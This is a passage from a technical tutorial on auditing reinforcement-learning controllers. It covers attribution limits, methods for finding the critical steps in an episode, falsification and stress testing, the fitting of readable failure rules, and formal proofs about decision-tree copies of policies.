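The theorem's conditions exclude some useful cases. All the common methods recover the behaviour of a linear controller, which is why the interventional values worked so well for the thermometers. The theorem also doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient is not complete. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the gradient correctly shows whether an input matters for small enough changes.

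It is also a worst-case result, and training may rarely produce the awkward models in the proof. But Bilodeau and colleagues show that even for simple curves of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ random and a suitable baseline, the sign of a complete and linear attribution is wrong between a quarter and half of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets and tested whether attribution methods could tell if increasing an input raised the output, and if the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and two other local methods did much better on some of the five tabular data sets, but no method did well on the three image data sets. None of these networks was a controller, but an auditor of a controller asks the same two questions.

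Bilodeau and colleagues suggest instead varying the input and querying the model many times. Suppose the auditor knows that the action never changes by more than 1 per unit of input. If the input has an effect of at least 0.01 somewhere in a range of 0.5, about 50 evenly spaced queries are enough to detect it. The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of inputs the auditor varies together. For ten inputs, they give an example that needs roughly 20,000 queries for a sensitivity above 90%. That is practical for a small network in simulation, but much less so on a physical robot.

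The theorem means that an auditor cannot infer a behaviour from an attribution alone, but the auditor can still use attributions to decide what to test first. Whether this saves work depends on the system. In the faulty-sensor experiment by Ziegler and colleagues, the policy's gradients identified most of the 37 faults, while picking sensors at random would have identified about one. An auditor can check this on their own system by planting a few known faults and counting how often the method ranks the right input near the top. Testing some low-scoring inputs as well can catch dependences that the attribution missed.

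### Finding the steps that decide the outcome

Input attributions explain a controller's actions, but whether it fails also depends on the plant it controls. To find which moments in an episode led to success or failure, the auditor has to relate what happened at each step to the final result.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *EDGE*, do this from logs alone. Their method takes the states, actions and final reward of many episodes, and doesn't need the policy's weights. A recurrent network summarises each step, and a Gaussian process, a statistical model that assigns similar values to similar inputs, then converts the summary of step $t$ into a number $f_t$. It takes into account how similar the steps are and how similar the episodes are as a whole. Finally, the method predicts the reward as a weighted sum,

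$$y\approx\sum_{t=1}^{T}w_t f_t,$$

and the weights $w_t$ give the importance of each step.

In the basic version, the weights are the same for every episode. This suits games that follow a similar schedule each time, but not a robot that trips at step 40 in one run and step 90 in the next. Guo and colleagues partly deal with this by also marking the steps in an episode that correlate strongly with the important ones, and they offer a variant whose weights depend on the episode. The number of operations for an exact Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of recorded steps, reaching about $8\times10^{15}$ for 1,000 episodes of 200 steps. Guo and colleagues avoid this by summarising the data with a much smaller set of representative points.

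To test an explanation, they replay an episode up to the longest unbroken run of important steps, take random actions during that run, and then let the policy finish. If the run lasts $l$ of the $T$ steps and the reward changes by $d$, the score is

$$\log\frac{l}{T}-\log\frac{|d|}{d_{\max}},$$

where $d_{\max}$ is the largest possible change and lower scores are better. Ten random actions out of 200 that change the reward by half the maximum score −2.3. So does a single random action that changes it by a twentieth. An auditor looking for serious failures would care much more about the first case, so it is better to report $l$ and $d$ separately. EDGE had the best scores in all three games tested: Pong and two contests between simulated humanoids.

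In a more demanding test, Guo and colleagues used 2,000 winning episodes to find the 30 steps that were most often critical, then made the agent act randomly at those steps in 500 new games. The table shows the change in the agent's win rate, in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| Method that chose the steps | Pong | You-Shall-Not-Pass | Kick-And-Defend |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDGE | −65 | −35 | −43 |
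| Gradient-based saliency on a reward predictor | −30 | −29 | −38 |
| Attention weights | −25 | −34 | −41 |
| Rationale network | −29 | −30 | −7 |
| Rudder (splits the predicted reward over the steps) | −20 | −33 | −22 |

EDGE is far ahead in Pong. In the other two games, it leads attention by one or two points, which is less than the variation between runs. This comparison only ranks the methods against each other. An auditor repeating it should add a row for 30 steps chosen at random, because random actions may do harm at any time.

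EDGE also helped find an input that mattered only at certain moments. In You-Shall-Not-Pass, a runner tries to get past a blocker, and one blocker had learned to win by falling over in a way that made the runner fall too. In a game that the runner lost, EDGE gave the highest weights to the steps with this behaviour. When Guo and colleagues hid the blocker from the runner at those steps, the runner's win rate rose by 35 points. With steps chosen by the other methods, it rose by between 9 and 25 points. This is much better evidence than the weights themselves, because it shows that changing what the runner observed made it win more often.

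The weights are less reliable on their own because EDGE learns them from correlations in the logs. In a lost game of Pong, it marked the last few steps, when the paddle missed the ball. But the ball may have been out of reach by then, so the decisive mistake may have come earlier.

### Blinding the controller where it does no harm

Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *StateMask*, use interventions from the start. They train a second network, the mask, which looks at the current state and outputs 0 or 1. If it outputs 0, the controller's own action goes ahead. If it outputs 1, a random action replaces it. *RICE* (2024), which uses StateMask as a component, gives the training objective as

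$$\min\;\bigl|\eta(\pi)-\eta(\bar\pi)\bigr|,$$

where $\eta$ is the expected total reward, $\pi$ the original policy and $\bar\pi$ the policy with the mask. A mask that never intervened would satisfy this perfectly, so the training also needs an incentive to replace as many actions as possible. The steps where the mask leaves the controller alone are then the important ones.

The auditor needs a simulator for this because the masked controller has to run many episodes to train the mask. Cheng and colleagues report that their explanations were more faithful than those from earlier methods in several popular test environments. When the auditor has only video of the episodes, *Learning to Identify Critical States for Reinforcement Learning from Videos* (2023) offers a method that learns to predict the return from the video, then masks parts of the video to find the states that matter.

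StateMask's measure of importance is related to VIPER's weight, but VIPER uses the worst action and StateMask uses a random one. Just before touchdown, the lander's actions were worth 100, 95 and 0, so the worst action loses 100 points but a random one loses only 35 on average. A controller with many harmless actions and one disastrous action can therefore look safe under random replacement. If the auditor suspects this, it makes sense to test the worst action as well.

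Redundant actions at different time steps cause the same problem as correlated inputs within a single step. Suppose a car can avoid a collision by braking at either of two moments, and the controller brakes at both. Replacing either action alone does no harm, so a test that changes one step at a time won't identify either as important. The mask can learn to replace the first and keep the second, or the reverse, without changing the reward. Which moment it marks as important may then depend on the random seed. Retraining the mask several times would show whether it does.

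The controller may also be acting correctly at an important step. These methods find the moments when a mistake would do a lot of harm. To find an actual mistake, the auditor has to try other actions at those moments and see whether any works better.

### Nudging every action and summarising the effect

Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, look for patterns over whole episodes. They add a small random shift $\delta_t$ to each of the controller's actions and record the states, actions and rewards that follow. They then fit a much simpler causal model with only one cause, $Z$, and one effect, the total reward $Y$:

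$$Z=\sum_{j}\sum_{t} g_{j,t}\bigl(X^{j}_{t}\bigr),\qquad Y=\alpha Z+\text{constant}+\text{noise}.$$

Here $X^j_t$ is the value of variable $j$ at step $t$, and each $g_{j,t}$ is a smooth curve. A second map of the same form converts the shifts into a change in $Z$. Training matches the simple model's response to the shifts as closely as possible to the real system's. The auditor gets two sets of heat maps, one showing which values of each variable go with high or low reward at each step, and the other showing which shifts in the action would raise or lower the reward.

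On a task in which the controller swings a pendulum upright and balances it, the maps showed that one policy did better swinging clockwise than anticlockwise. The task is symmetrical, so this was a flaw in the policy. Comparing the average rewards from starting positions on the left and right confirmed the flaw. For another policy, the maps indicated that more negative torque near the end would help. The recorded motion showed that this was because the pendulum kept tipping over in the positive direction, and the policy then drove it through a full turn to recover.

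The method also produced maps for a simulated robot arm that plays table tennis. These maps associated low reward with swinging too early, with balls near the outside edge of the table, and with balls that bounced close to the net. The positions of 400 balls that the robot missed were consistent with the maps.

These are the kinds of failure an auditor wants to find, but the method takes a lot of computation. For each policy, Kekić and colleagues ran 100,000 different sequences of shifts with 100 episodes each. This took about 150 hours on one processor core for the pendulum and about 3,400 hours for table tennis, plus a few hours on a graphics processor to fit the maps. The pendulum policy had trained on one million steps, while explaining it took two billion. An auditor could have found the clockwise bias with far less computation by plotting reward against starting position, but would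 have had to think of that plot first.

Kekić and colleagues prove that the summary is unique, apart from its scale and offset, if the noise is additive, its distribution meets a mild technical condition, $Z$ affects $Y$, and the simple model matches the real system exactly for every possible shift. Real data meet the last condition only approximately. Kekić and colleagues also conjecture that infinitely many summaries fit equally well if part of the range of shifts is untested. An auditor should therefore fit the maps again with new shifts and keep only the patterns that reappear.

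Because $Z$ is a sum of separate curves, it also cannot represent a failure that occurs only when two conditions combine, such as high speed on a wet surface. Averaging over all episodes can also hide a real weakness. For example, when the temperature plant's actuator is at half strength, the controller pushes too gently, and a deviation of 1 becomes 0.7 after one step. Shifting the first action by −0.2 improves this to 0.6, but if the deviation starts at −1, the same shift worsens the result from −0.7 to −0.8. If warm and cold starts are equally common, the map for the shifts shows no direction that helps, even though pushing harder would help in every episode. Fitting separate maps for warm and cold starts would reveal the weakness.

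## Searching for failures and describing them in readable rules

An explanation of a policy helps readers find only the failures they think to look for. Someone who reads a copy of a lander's controller may notice that it ignores fuel and test a landing with an almost empty tank, but only if they think about fuel. Experiments that change one suspected factor have the same limitation. The opposite approach is to have a computer search for failures without any theory about the policy, and then explain the ones it finds.

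The search program picks a starting state and a series of disturbances, such as gusts, sensor errors or the moves of other drivers. It then runs the closed loop in a simulator and records the outcome. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) divides this work into three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. According to Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), only two of the nine available tools in the survey went beyond the first task. Three of the survey's authors also helped write *Algorithms for Validation* (Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, 2026), a textbook on validating safety-critical systems.

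### Falsification

Falsification is the search for a run that violates a stated requirement. To guide the search, the auditor needs a safety margin $\rho$, a number that is negative when a run fails and otherwise measures how far the run was from failing. Kundu, Gon and Ray (2025), in *Data-Driven Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, define it so that the margin for "the altitude must always stay above zero" is the lowest altitude in the run. If a condition only has to hold once, the margin is the best value in the run. If two requirements must both hold, it is the smaller of their margins. They call this number "robustness", a word that also has other meanings.

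With $\tau(s_0,\mathbf d)$ the run that starts in state $s_0$ and meets the disturbances $\mathbf d=(d_1,\dots,d_T)$, the problem is

$$\min_{s_0,\;\mathbf d}\;\rho\bigl(\tau(s_0,\mathbf d)\bigr),$$

over all the starting states and disturbances that the auditor allows. The search can stop at the first negative value. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026) notes that falsification therefore doesn't need an exhaustive search, unlike a proof of safety, and requires fewer assumptions about the controller.

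The choice of margin can make the search much easier or harder. In the temperature plant with the controller $u=-x$, the deviation follows $x'=(1.2-b)x$, where $b$ is the strength of the actuator. Suppose the deviation starts at 1 and its size must stay below 2 for ten steps. The obvious margin, 2 minus the largest deviation in the run, is 1 for every $b$ between 0.2 and 2.2 because the largest deviation is the one at the start. An optimiser that starts at $b=1$ therefore gets no direction from it, since small changes in $b$ leave the margin unchanged. Using the final deviation instead gives a margin of 2.00 at $b=1$, 1.40 at $b=0.25$ and 0.37 at $b=0.15$, and the margin turns negative just below $b=0.13$.

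A simpler method is to test every point on a grid. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) does this for a driving policy, with a grid over six quantities that include the weather and how long the car waits before it starts the manoeuvre. The failure region is the set of grid points at which the policy fails the test. Grids are easy to understand, but four values for each of six quantities already make 4,096 points. A grid can also miss failures that occur between its points. The study's four kinds of weather give only three levels of road friction (0.9, 0.85 and 0.6), so the grid would miss a failure that occurs only around 0.7. The study's list of failure modes also leaves out actuator faults and sensing errors, as its authors acknowledge.

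### The most likely failure

A falsifier may return a crash that requires ten freak gusts in a row. Adaptive stress testing looks for likely failures instead. It uses a model of how probable each disturbance is, and solves

$$\max_{\mathbf d}\;p(\mathbf d)\quad\text{such that}\quad \rho\bigl(\tau(s_0,\mathbf d)\bigr)<0 .$$

In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee (2018) treats this as a reinforcement-learning problem in which the learner controls the environment rather than the vehicle. At each step the learner chooses a disturbance, the simulator applies it, and the system under test responds. The logarithm of $p(\mathbf d)$ is a sum over the steps, so the learner can receive the log-probability of each disturbance as its reward, with a large penalty if the run ends without a failure. Lee used the method to find likely near-collisions for a prototype aircraft collision-avoidance system.

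*Interpretable Safety Validation for Autonomous Vehicles* (Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) gives the example of a car turning left across the path of an oncoming vehicle. In each 0.18-second step, the oncoming vehicle drives normally with probability 0.976. It brakes moderately or accelerates moderately with probability 0.01 each, and it brakes hard, accelerates hard, switches its turn signal or changes its intention to turn with probability 0.001 each. If either one misleading turn signal or two hard accelerations in a row would cause a crash, stress testing should return the turn signal, because it is 1,000 times as likely.

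The learner can also find failures that are of little use. Corso, Du and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation*, report that stress testing tends to find crashes that no driver could avoid, and to find the same type of crash repeatedly. When they built knowledge about driving into the search, it found a wider variety of failures. *Scalable Autonomous Vehicle Safety Validation through Dynamic Programming and Scene Decomposition* (2020) instead estimates the whole distribution of failures and draws many examples from it.

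Lee also describes a version that searches for disturbances under which one system fails and another doesn't. An auditor with a readable copy of a system could use this version to look for failures of the original that the copy doesn't reproduce.

### The probability of failure

The most likely failure can be a small part of the total risk. A single failure sequence with a probability of 0.001 adds less risk than 5,000 others with a probability of 0.000001 each, which add up to 0.005. The auditor could estimate the total by drawing disturbances from $p$ and counting the failures, but this is very slow when failures are rare.

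Importance sampling draws the disturbances from another distribution $q$, which makes failures more common, and corrects for this with a weight:

$$P(\text{failure})=\mathbb E_{\mathbf d\sim q}\left[\mathbb 1\{\rho<0\}\,\frac{p(\mathbf d)}{q(\mathbf d)}\right].$$

Suppose the car in the left turn crashes exactly when the oncoming vehicle accelerates hard in both of the first two steps. This has probability $0.001^2$, or one in a million. To estimate it with a relative standard error of 10%, the auditor would need about 100 million ordinary runs. If $q$ instead gives the seven options equal probability in those two steps and leaves the later steps unchanged, one run in 49 crashes on average. Each crash has the weight $(0.001\times 7)^2=0.000049$, so the expected estimate is $0.000049/49$, which is again one in a million. About 4,800 runs give the same accuracy.

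This works well because $q$ changes only the steps that matter. If the auditor makes the choice uniform in all ten steps, a run with no disturbances gets a weight of over 200 million, and runs with many disturbances get weights close to zero. A handful of runs can then dominate the estimate. Worse, $q$ may almost never produce some type of failure that $p$ does produce. The estimate will then usually be too low, and the auditor can't tell this from the results. The cross-entropy method learns $q$ by repeatedly refitting it to the worst runs so far. Moss points out in a Stanford thesis that this method can get stuck in a local minimum, which here means concentrating on one kind of failure and missing others.

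### Fitting a tree to the outcomes

A search produces a list of failed runs, which can be as hard to read as the policy, so the next step is to fit a readable model that predicts from a run's conditions whether it fails. Suppose an auditor runs a delivery robot 1,000 times with random payloads, floor friction and other conditions, and it falls in 50 of them. CART, the tree-fitting algorithm that VIPER also uses, looks for the split that best separates the falls from the successes. A common way to score a split is by the impurity of the resulting groups, $2p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the share of runs in a group that failed. Impurity is zero when all the runs in a group have the same outcome.

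Before any split, the impurity is $2\times0.05\times0.95=0.095$. Splitting at a payload of 8 kg lowers the average impurity to 0.078, and splitting the heavy payloads at a friction of 0.4 lowers it to 0.032. The result is a tree with three leaves:

| Conditions | Runs | Falls | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload up to 8 kg | 800 | 3 | 0.4% |
| Payload over 8 kg, friction at least 0.4 | 140 | 2 | 1.4% |
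| Payload over 8 kg, friction below 0.4 | 60 | 45 | 75% |

The last row gives the rule "the robot falls when it carries more than 8 kg on a floor with friction below 0.4". Its precision, the share of the runs it covers that failed, is $45/60=75\%$. Its recall, the share of all failures that it covers, is $45/50=90\%$. The failure rate inside the rule is 15 times the base rate of 5%. Outside the rule, 5 of 940 runs failed, or about 0.5%. Those five falls may belong to another failure regime, so it makes sense to repeat the search with heavy loads on slippery floors excluded.

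An auditor should report all of these numbers because each can look good alone. A rule that covers all 1,000 runs has 100% recall, and a rule that covers only one failed run has 100% precision.

Trees give sharp thresholds, but the risk often rises gradually. *ROBOGATE* (2026), a system for testing robot policies before deployment, concentrates its runs near the boundary between success and failure and fits a logistic regression, which can serve as an operating limit. Suppose that for the delivery robot the fit is

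$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=-9+0.8\,m-5\,\mu,$$

with $p$ the probability of a fall, $m$ the payload in kilograms and $\mu$ the friction. To keep $p$ below 1%, the left side has to be below about −4.6, so the payload must stay below $5.5+6.25\mu$. That is 8 kg at a friction of 0.4 and 10.5 kg at 0.8. An operator can follow this limit without knowing anything about the policy.

### Why the rule needs fresh runs

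The 75% and 90% figures are probably too favourable. The algorithm chose 8 kg and 0.4 because those thresholds worked well on these 1,000 runs, and part of that success may be luck. Suppose a search tries 1,000 meaningless rules that each cover ten runs. With a base rate of 5%, about 11 or 12 of these rules will cover three or more failures by chance. Their observed failure rate will be at least six times the base rate, although their true rate is still 5%.

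*Interpretable Rules for Online Failure Prediction* (2025) contains an extreme case from the Porto metro. A rule that flags any window where a flow meter's maximum reading is above 9.58 catches every failure window in the data and none of the tens of thousands of normal ones. But the failure windows come from only two failures. Many different thresholds on many sensors might have separated two failures perfectly, so the rule needs testing on more failures before anyone relies on it.

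To test the delivery robot's rule, the auditor should write it down, stop adjusting it, and run the robot under new conditions that satisfy it. If 70 of 100 fresh runs fail, the true failure rate where the rule applies is probably between 60% and 78%. To estimate recall, the share of all failures that the rule covers, the auditor also needs fresh runs where the rule doesn't apply. The auditor may need more of these runs, because failures are rare there.

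All the test runs should come from the distribution the claim is about. Runs from a falsifier or a stress test can suggest a rule, but they contain far too many failures to estimate a failure rate. A rule that passes can still be wrong about the cause, so the auditor has to change one factor at a time to check.

### Letting the rule guide the search

Kundu and colleagues combine the two steps. They run a system under random conditions, record the safety margin of each run, and fit a tree that predicts the margin from the conditions. This tree is a learned system model, not a surrogate policy. They then find a leaf with a negative predicted margin, or the one closest to zero if none is negative. The conditions on the path to that leaf form a rule. They test the rule with new simulations inside the region it describes, add the results to the data, and refit the tree if they need more failures.

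A tree trained to predict the margin can show where the system came closest to failing, even if every run so far has succeeded. Training it on outcomes would not work in that case, because every run would have the same label.

In tests on 37 requirements for simulated systems, the method found violations of 33. For one system, an automatic ground-collision avoidance system for the F-16 fighter, it needed 400 simulations to find the first crash but only 100 more to find the other 49. This is good evidence that the rule described a real failure region. The method isn't always the fastest way to find a single failure. A competing tool found an F-16 crash after an average of 21 simulations. The tree's advantage is that it also gives the auditor a description of the failure region.

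That description may need simplifying. In one of the paper's illustrations, the rule requires an angle to be at most 4.18 and also at most 7.525, so the second condition is redundant.

### Rules about what happens when

A tree works well when a few numbers describe the conditions of a run. Many failures depend instead on the order of events, such as a driver who signals and then doesn't turn. Signal temporal logic is a formal language for describing such patterns. To the usual "and", "or" and "not", it adds "always" and "eventually", each applied over a time interval. For example, $\square_{[0,2]}(a>3)$ means that the acceleration stays above 3 for the first two seconds, and $\lozenge_{[0,2]}(a>3)$ means that it exceeds 3 at some moment during those two seconds.

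Corso and Kochenderfer search for a formula describing disturbances that often cause failures and are likely to occur. They start with 1,000 random formulas. For each one, they draw disturbances that satisfy the formula, run the simulator, and average the probability of the disturbances, counting runs without a crash as zero. They keep the best formulas, swap parts between them, change other parts at random, and repeat this for 30 generations. To draw the disturbances, they convert each formula into limits and sample within those limits, because drawing at random until some disturbances satisfy a strict formula would take far too long.

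The tested driving policy uses handwritten rules, but the method needs only the simulator and would work the same way for a neural network. The table compares the crash rate under each formula with that of an importance-sampling baseline.

| Situation | Formula in words | Crash rate under the formula | Baseline crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left turn, slow oncoming vehicle | It accelerates hard in the first two steps | 96.8% | 0.8% |
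| Left turn, fast and distant oncoming vehicle | It switches its signal or brakes hard in the first two steps | 16.4% | 0.18% |
| Crosswalk, accurate sensors | The pedestrian has one exact acceleration throughout | 100% | 13% |
| Crosswalk, noisy sensors | The same, with one exact error in the measured speed | 100% | 8% |

In a third left turn, the formula was that the oncoming vehicle switches its signal in the first step and continues straight ahead. The car pulled out as if the other vehicle would turn, which led to a crash in 99.4% of runs. An engineer can act on this formula immediately because it shows that the car relies too heavily on turn signals.

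These crash rates don't show how much each rule contributes to the overall risk. In the model, the oncoming vehicle accelerates hard twice in a row in about one start per million, and it switches its signal in the first step in about one start per thousand. The two crash rates are almost equal, so the misleading signal causes about 1,000 times as many crashes across all starts. An auditor should multiply the failure rate under a rule's conditions by how often those conditions occur.

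The crosswalk formulas are less useful than their 100% crash rate suggests. A pedestrian who accelerates at exactly 0.019 metres per second squared in one direction and −0.026 in the other follows a single path, and the probability of any exact path is zero. It would be better to replace each value with a range, widen the range until the crash rate falls, and report where that happens.

### When the conditions are pictures

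For a robot arm that works from camera images, the conditions may include the colour of the table or the shape of an object, which don't fit easily into a tree of thresholds. *RoboMD* (Sagar, Duan et al., 2024) converts images and short text descriptions into lists of 512 numbers, arranged so that conditions with similar outcomes lie close together. A reinforcement-learning agent then searches this space for failures. Given one failed and one successful condition, it ranked the failed one as riskier 76% to 84% of the time on three tasks, compared with 50% for guessing. On 21 variations missing from its training data, its accuracy was 61% to 80%, depending on the task and the policy.

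During its search, the agent takes the outcome of each condition from the most similar recorded example instead of running the robot, so a new failure is only a prediction until someone tests it on the robot. The output is a ranking, which can put a red table ahead of green lighting but doesn't show how dim the light has to be before the robot fails. An auditor can use the ranking to decide what to test first, and then fit a rule to the results.

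### What it means when the search finds nothing

Suppose an auditor runs a controller $n$ times under independent random conditions and sees no failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this would be $(1-p)^n$. To claim at 95% confidence that the rate is below $p$, the auditor needs this chance to be at most 5%, so

$$n\ge\frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}\approx\frac{3}{p}.$$

| Claim: the failure rate is below | Failure-free runs needed |
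|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million |

If one run fails, the auditor needs about 4,740 runs in total to show that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The auditor should choose the number of runs in advance, because continuing until the result looks good makes the stated confidence wrong. The runs also have to be independent. Three thousand time steps from ten episodes count as ten runs, and 3,000 episodes on the same ten patches of terrain provide much less evidence about new terrain than 3,000 episodes on different patches would.

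Failures can be rare in random testing but easy to find with a guided search. For an adaptive cruise control system, Kundu and colleagues found no crashes in 2,000 random simulations, which is evidence that the crash rate is below about 0.15%. Their tree-guided search found a crash in all ten attempts. Both results can be correct, because the dangerous conditions may make up a tiny part of the distribution. If an attacker or an unlucky combination of settings could bring about those conditions, the auditor should give more weight to the guided search.

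The formula doesn't apply when a guided search finds nothing, because the runs are not random draws. The search may have been too weak. The tree-guided method found no violation of one requirement on the gap between two cars in a chase, but another tool found one in each of its ten attempts, after about 1,350 simulations on average. An auditor can test the search on planted faults, as with attributions.

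The 3,000 runs also support claims only about the distribution they came from. The delivery robot might move to a site where 30% of its trips, instead of 6%, combine a heavy payload with a slippery floor. If the failure rates inside and outside the rule stay the same, its overall failure rate rises from 5% to about 23%. An auditor who has the rule can calculate this before the robot moves, but one who has only the 5% figure would have to run new tests.

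## Proving properties of a readable controller

A search can test only a finite number of runs, so a controller that passes them all may still fail in an untested one. A proof can cover infinitely many runs. For example, in the temperature plant with the controller $u=-x$, the deviation follows $x'=(1.2-b)x$, so it shrinks by at least 30% at every step, for every actuator strength $b$ from 0.5 to 1.9 and every starting deviation.

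To prove something about a controller, an auditor needs a property written as a formula, a model of the plant, and a controller in a form that a solver can handle. Bastani and colleagues met the last requirement by using VIPER to copy neural networks into decision trees. They had no model of Atari Pong's dynamics, so they could not prove that their tree for the game never loses. They wrote a toy version of Pong instead.

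### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A satisfiability solver takes a list of constraints and either finds values that meet them all or proves that no such values exist. To prove a property, the auditor asks the solver for values that would violate it. For example, the tree that copied the temperature controller outputs −0.9 for every deviation above 0.8. To find out whether the deviation can grow, the auditor enters

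$$x\ge 0.8,\qquad x'=1.2x-0.9,\qquad x'>x.$$

The solver might return the counterexample $x=5$, $x'=5.1$. If the auditor adds the constraint $x\le 4.5$, no values satisfy all the constraints, which proves that no deviation between 0.8 and 4.5 grows in the next step.

In toy Pong, a ball bounces without friction off the top and sides of a screen 30 units wide and 20 high, and off a paddle 8 units long at the bottom. The controller loses if the ball reaches the bottom where there is no paddle. To avoid checking an unlimited number of steps, Bastani and colleagues proved that if the ball starts in the upper half of the screen, it returns there within 40 steps. They assume a vertical speed of at least 1 unit per step, so 40 steps are enough for the ball to travel down and back up. The same proof applies after each return, so the ball keeps returning and the controller never loses.

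Let $s_t$ be the state at step $t$ (the ball's position and velocity, and the paddle's position) and $Y_0$ the set of states with the ball in the upper half. A tree with constant leaves divides the states into regions $S_1,\dots,S_k$, and within each region the closed loop follows one linear formula $\beta_i$. The property is

$$\phi_1\wedge\dots\wedge\phi_{40}\wedge(s_0\in Y_0)\;\Rightarrow\;(s_1\in Y_0)\vee\dots\vee(s_{40}\in Y_0),$$

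$$\text{where}\quad \phi_t=\bigwedge_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(s_{t-1}\in S_i\Rightarrow s_t=\beta_i^{\top}s_{t-1}\bigr).$$

(The paper prints "or" between the regions in $\phi_t$, but this would leave the motion almost unconstrained, so it has to be "and".) The formula contains only linear inequalities and logical connectives, which the solver Z3 can handle. Z3 searches for a run that makes the formula false.

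### A perfect score, a counterexample and two repairs

The neural network for toy Pong averaged 250 steps, the maximum, over 50 games. Its copy, a tree with 31 nodes, also had a perfect score. But Z3 found a counterexample in which the ball starts near the edge of the screen, and the paddle moves back and forth and can miss it. Fifty games without a loss show only, at 95% confidence, that the controller loses fewer than about 6% of games.

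Bastani and colleagues examined the counterexample by hand and found a region of states in which the tree took a clearly bad action. They added a rule at the top of the tree that chooses a safer action in that region. They also tried leaving the tree unchanged and lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. After each change they ran the solver again, and it proved in less than five seconds that the controller never loses.

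Lengthening the paddle changes the plant but not the controller, which still produces the bad action. The proof therefore depends on the longer paddle, and refitting the old one would bring the fault back.

The second example was cart-pole, with a controller that moves the cart to the right while keeping the pole up. Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that a three-node tree keeps the pole from falling too far during the first ten steps of a 200-step episode. The proof replaces the true motion of the pole with a linear approximation, which is good while the pole is nearly upright. The result is useful, but it does not prove that the pole never falls.

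### Stability and the region of attraction

A controller is stable if it brings the system to its target from every nearby state. The region of attraction is the set of starting states from which this works. The usual way to prove stability is to find a Lyapunov function $V$, which behaves like stored energy. It is zero at the target, positive everywhere else in the region, and always decreasing as the system moves.

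For the temperature plant, $V=x^2$ works. Suppose the controller is $u=-x$ but the actuator can't exceed a magnitude of 1. For deviations up to 1, the plant gives $x'=0.2x$, and $V$ falls. For larger ones, $x'=1.2x-1$, which is smaller than $x$ only if $x<5$. Every deviation between −5 and 5 therefore returns to the target, and a deviation of 5.1 keeps growing. If the actuator has only half its nominal strength, $x'=1.2x-0.5$ for deviations above 1, and the limit falls from 5 to 2.5. A proof that assumes full strength would then be wrong about a deviation of 3, which no longer returns to the target.

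Bastani and colleagues trained a cart-pole network to balance the pole without moving to the right, then copied it into a decision tree. Both controllers earned a perfect reward of 200, but neither was stable. The reward requires only that the pole stay above a certain height, so the pole can sway forever without losing any reward. An auditor who needs the pole to settle has to check for that separately.

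To get a stable controller, they instead copied an iterative linear quadratic regulator, a classical method that computes actions from a model of the plant. It is stable by design, at least for the plant's linear approximation. The copy had three nodes, with a linear formula in each leaf, and again scored 200.

They then looked for a Lyapunov function of the form $V(s)=s^\top Ps$, where $s$ is the state and $P$ a matrix. The check has to cover infinitely many states, and sum-of-squares optimisation makes this possible. A polynomial such as $x^2-2xy+2y^2$ can never be negative because it equals $(x-y)^2+y^2$, and a computer can search for such rewritings. With $f_\pi$ the motion under the controller, the problem is to find the largest $\rho$ for which some matrix $\Lambda$ satisfies

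$$(s^\top\Lambda s)\,\bigl(s^\top P f_\pi(s)\bigr)+(\rho-s^\top P s)\,\lVert s\rVert^2\le 0,\qquad s^\top\Lambda s\ge 0\quad\text{for all } s.$$

Wherever $V(s)<\rho$ and $s\neq 0$, the second term is positive, so the first must be negative. Its factor $s^\top\Lambda s$ is nonnegative, so $s^\top Pf_\pi(s)$ must be negative, which means $V$ is decreasing.

The computation took 3.9 seconds and gave $\rho=3.75$. This shows that the region of attraction includes every state in which all four measurements are within 0.03 of the target. For the pole's angle, that is about 1.7 degrees if the unit is radians. An older method that checks states one small cell at a time ran for over ten minutes and covered $10^{-15}$ of the volume.

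The proof uses a polynomial approximation of cart-pole, accurate to the fifth power of the state, and analyses only the leaf that contains the target. Bastani and colleagues take the region of attraction of that leaf's formula and keep the part inside the leaf. Strictly, this isn't enough, because a run that starts inside the leaf could leave it on the way to the target, and another formula would then take over. The auditor should therefore choose $\rho$ small enough that the whole set $V(s)\le\rho$ fits inside the leaf.

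### How far the input can move before the action changes

An auditor doesn't need a model of the plant to prove that small sensor errors won't change a tree's action in a given state, because this kind of robustness depends only on the policy. For example, a tree might control a car approaching an obstacle. It first tests the gap, and accelerates if the gap is more than 20 metres. Otherwise it tests the speed, and coasts if the speed is at most 8 metres per second or brakes if it is higher.

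Suppose the gap is 21 and the speed is 5, so the car accelerates. For each leaf with another action, the auditor finds the closest state that reaches it. For the braking leaf, this is the linear program

$$\min\;\varepsilon\quad\text{such that}\quad g\le 20,\quad v\ge 8,\quad |g-21|\le\varepsilon,\quad |v-5|\le\varepsilon,$$

where $g$ is the gap and $v$ the speed. (Bastani and colleagues print a maximum, but their text asks for the closest state.) Both readings may change at the same time, so the larger change sets the distance.

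| Leaf | Change needed in the gap | Change needed in the speed | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coast | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Brake | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The smallest distance is 1, so the car keeps accelerating as long as both readings are off by less than 1. The linear program can't determine whether the car should accelerate towards an obstacle 21 metres away.

For the 769-node Pong tree, Bastani and colleagues computed this distance at five random states. It ranged from 0.5 to 2.8, and each calculation took less than three seconds. Each calculation took 36 to 40 seconds for the much larger trees produced by DAgger.

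### A proof for the copy does not cover the original

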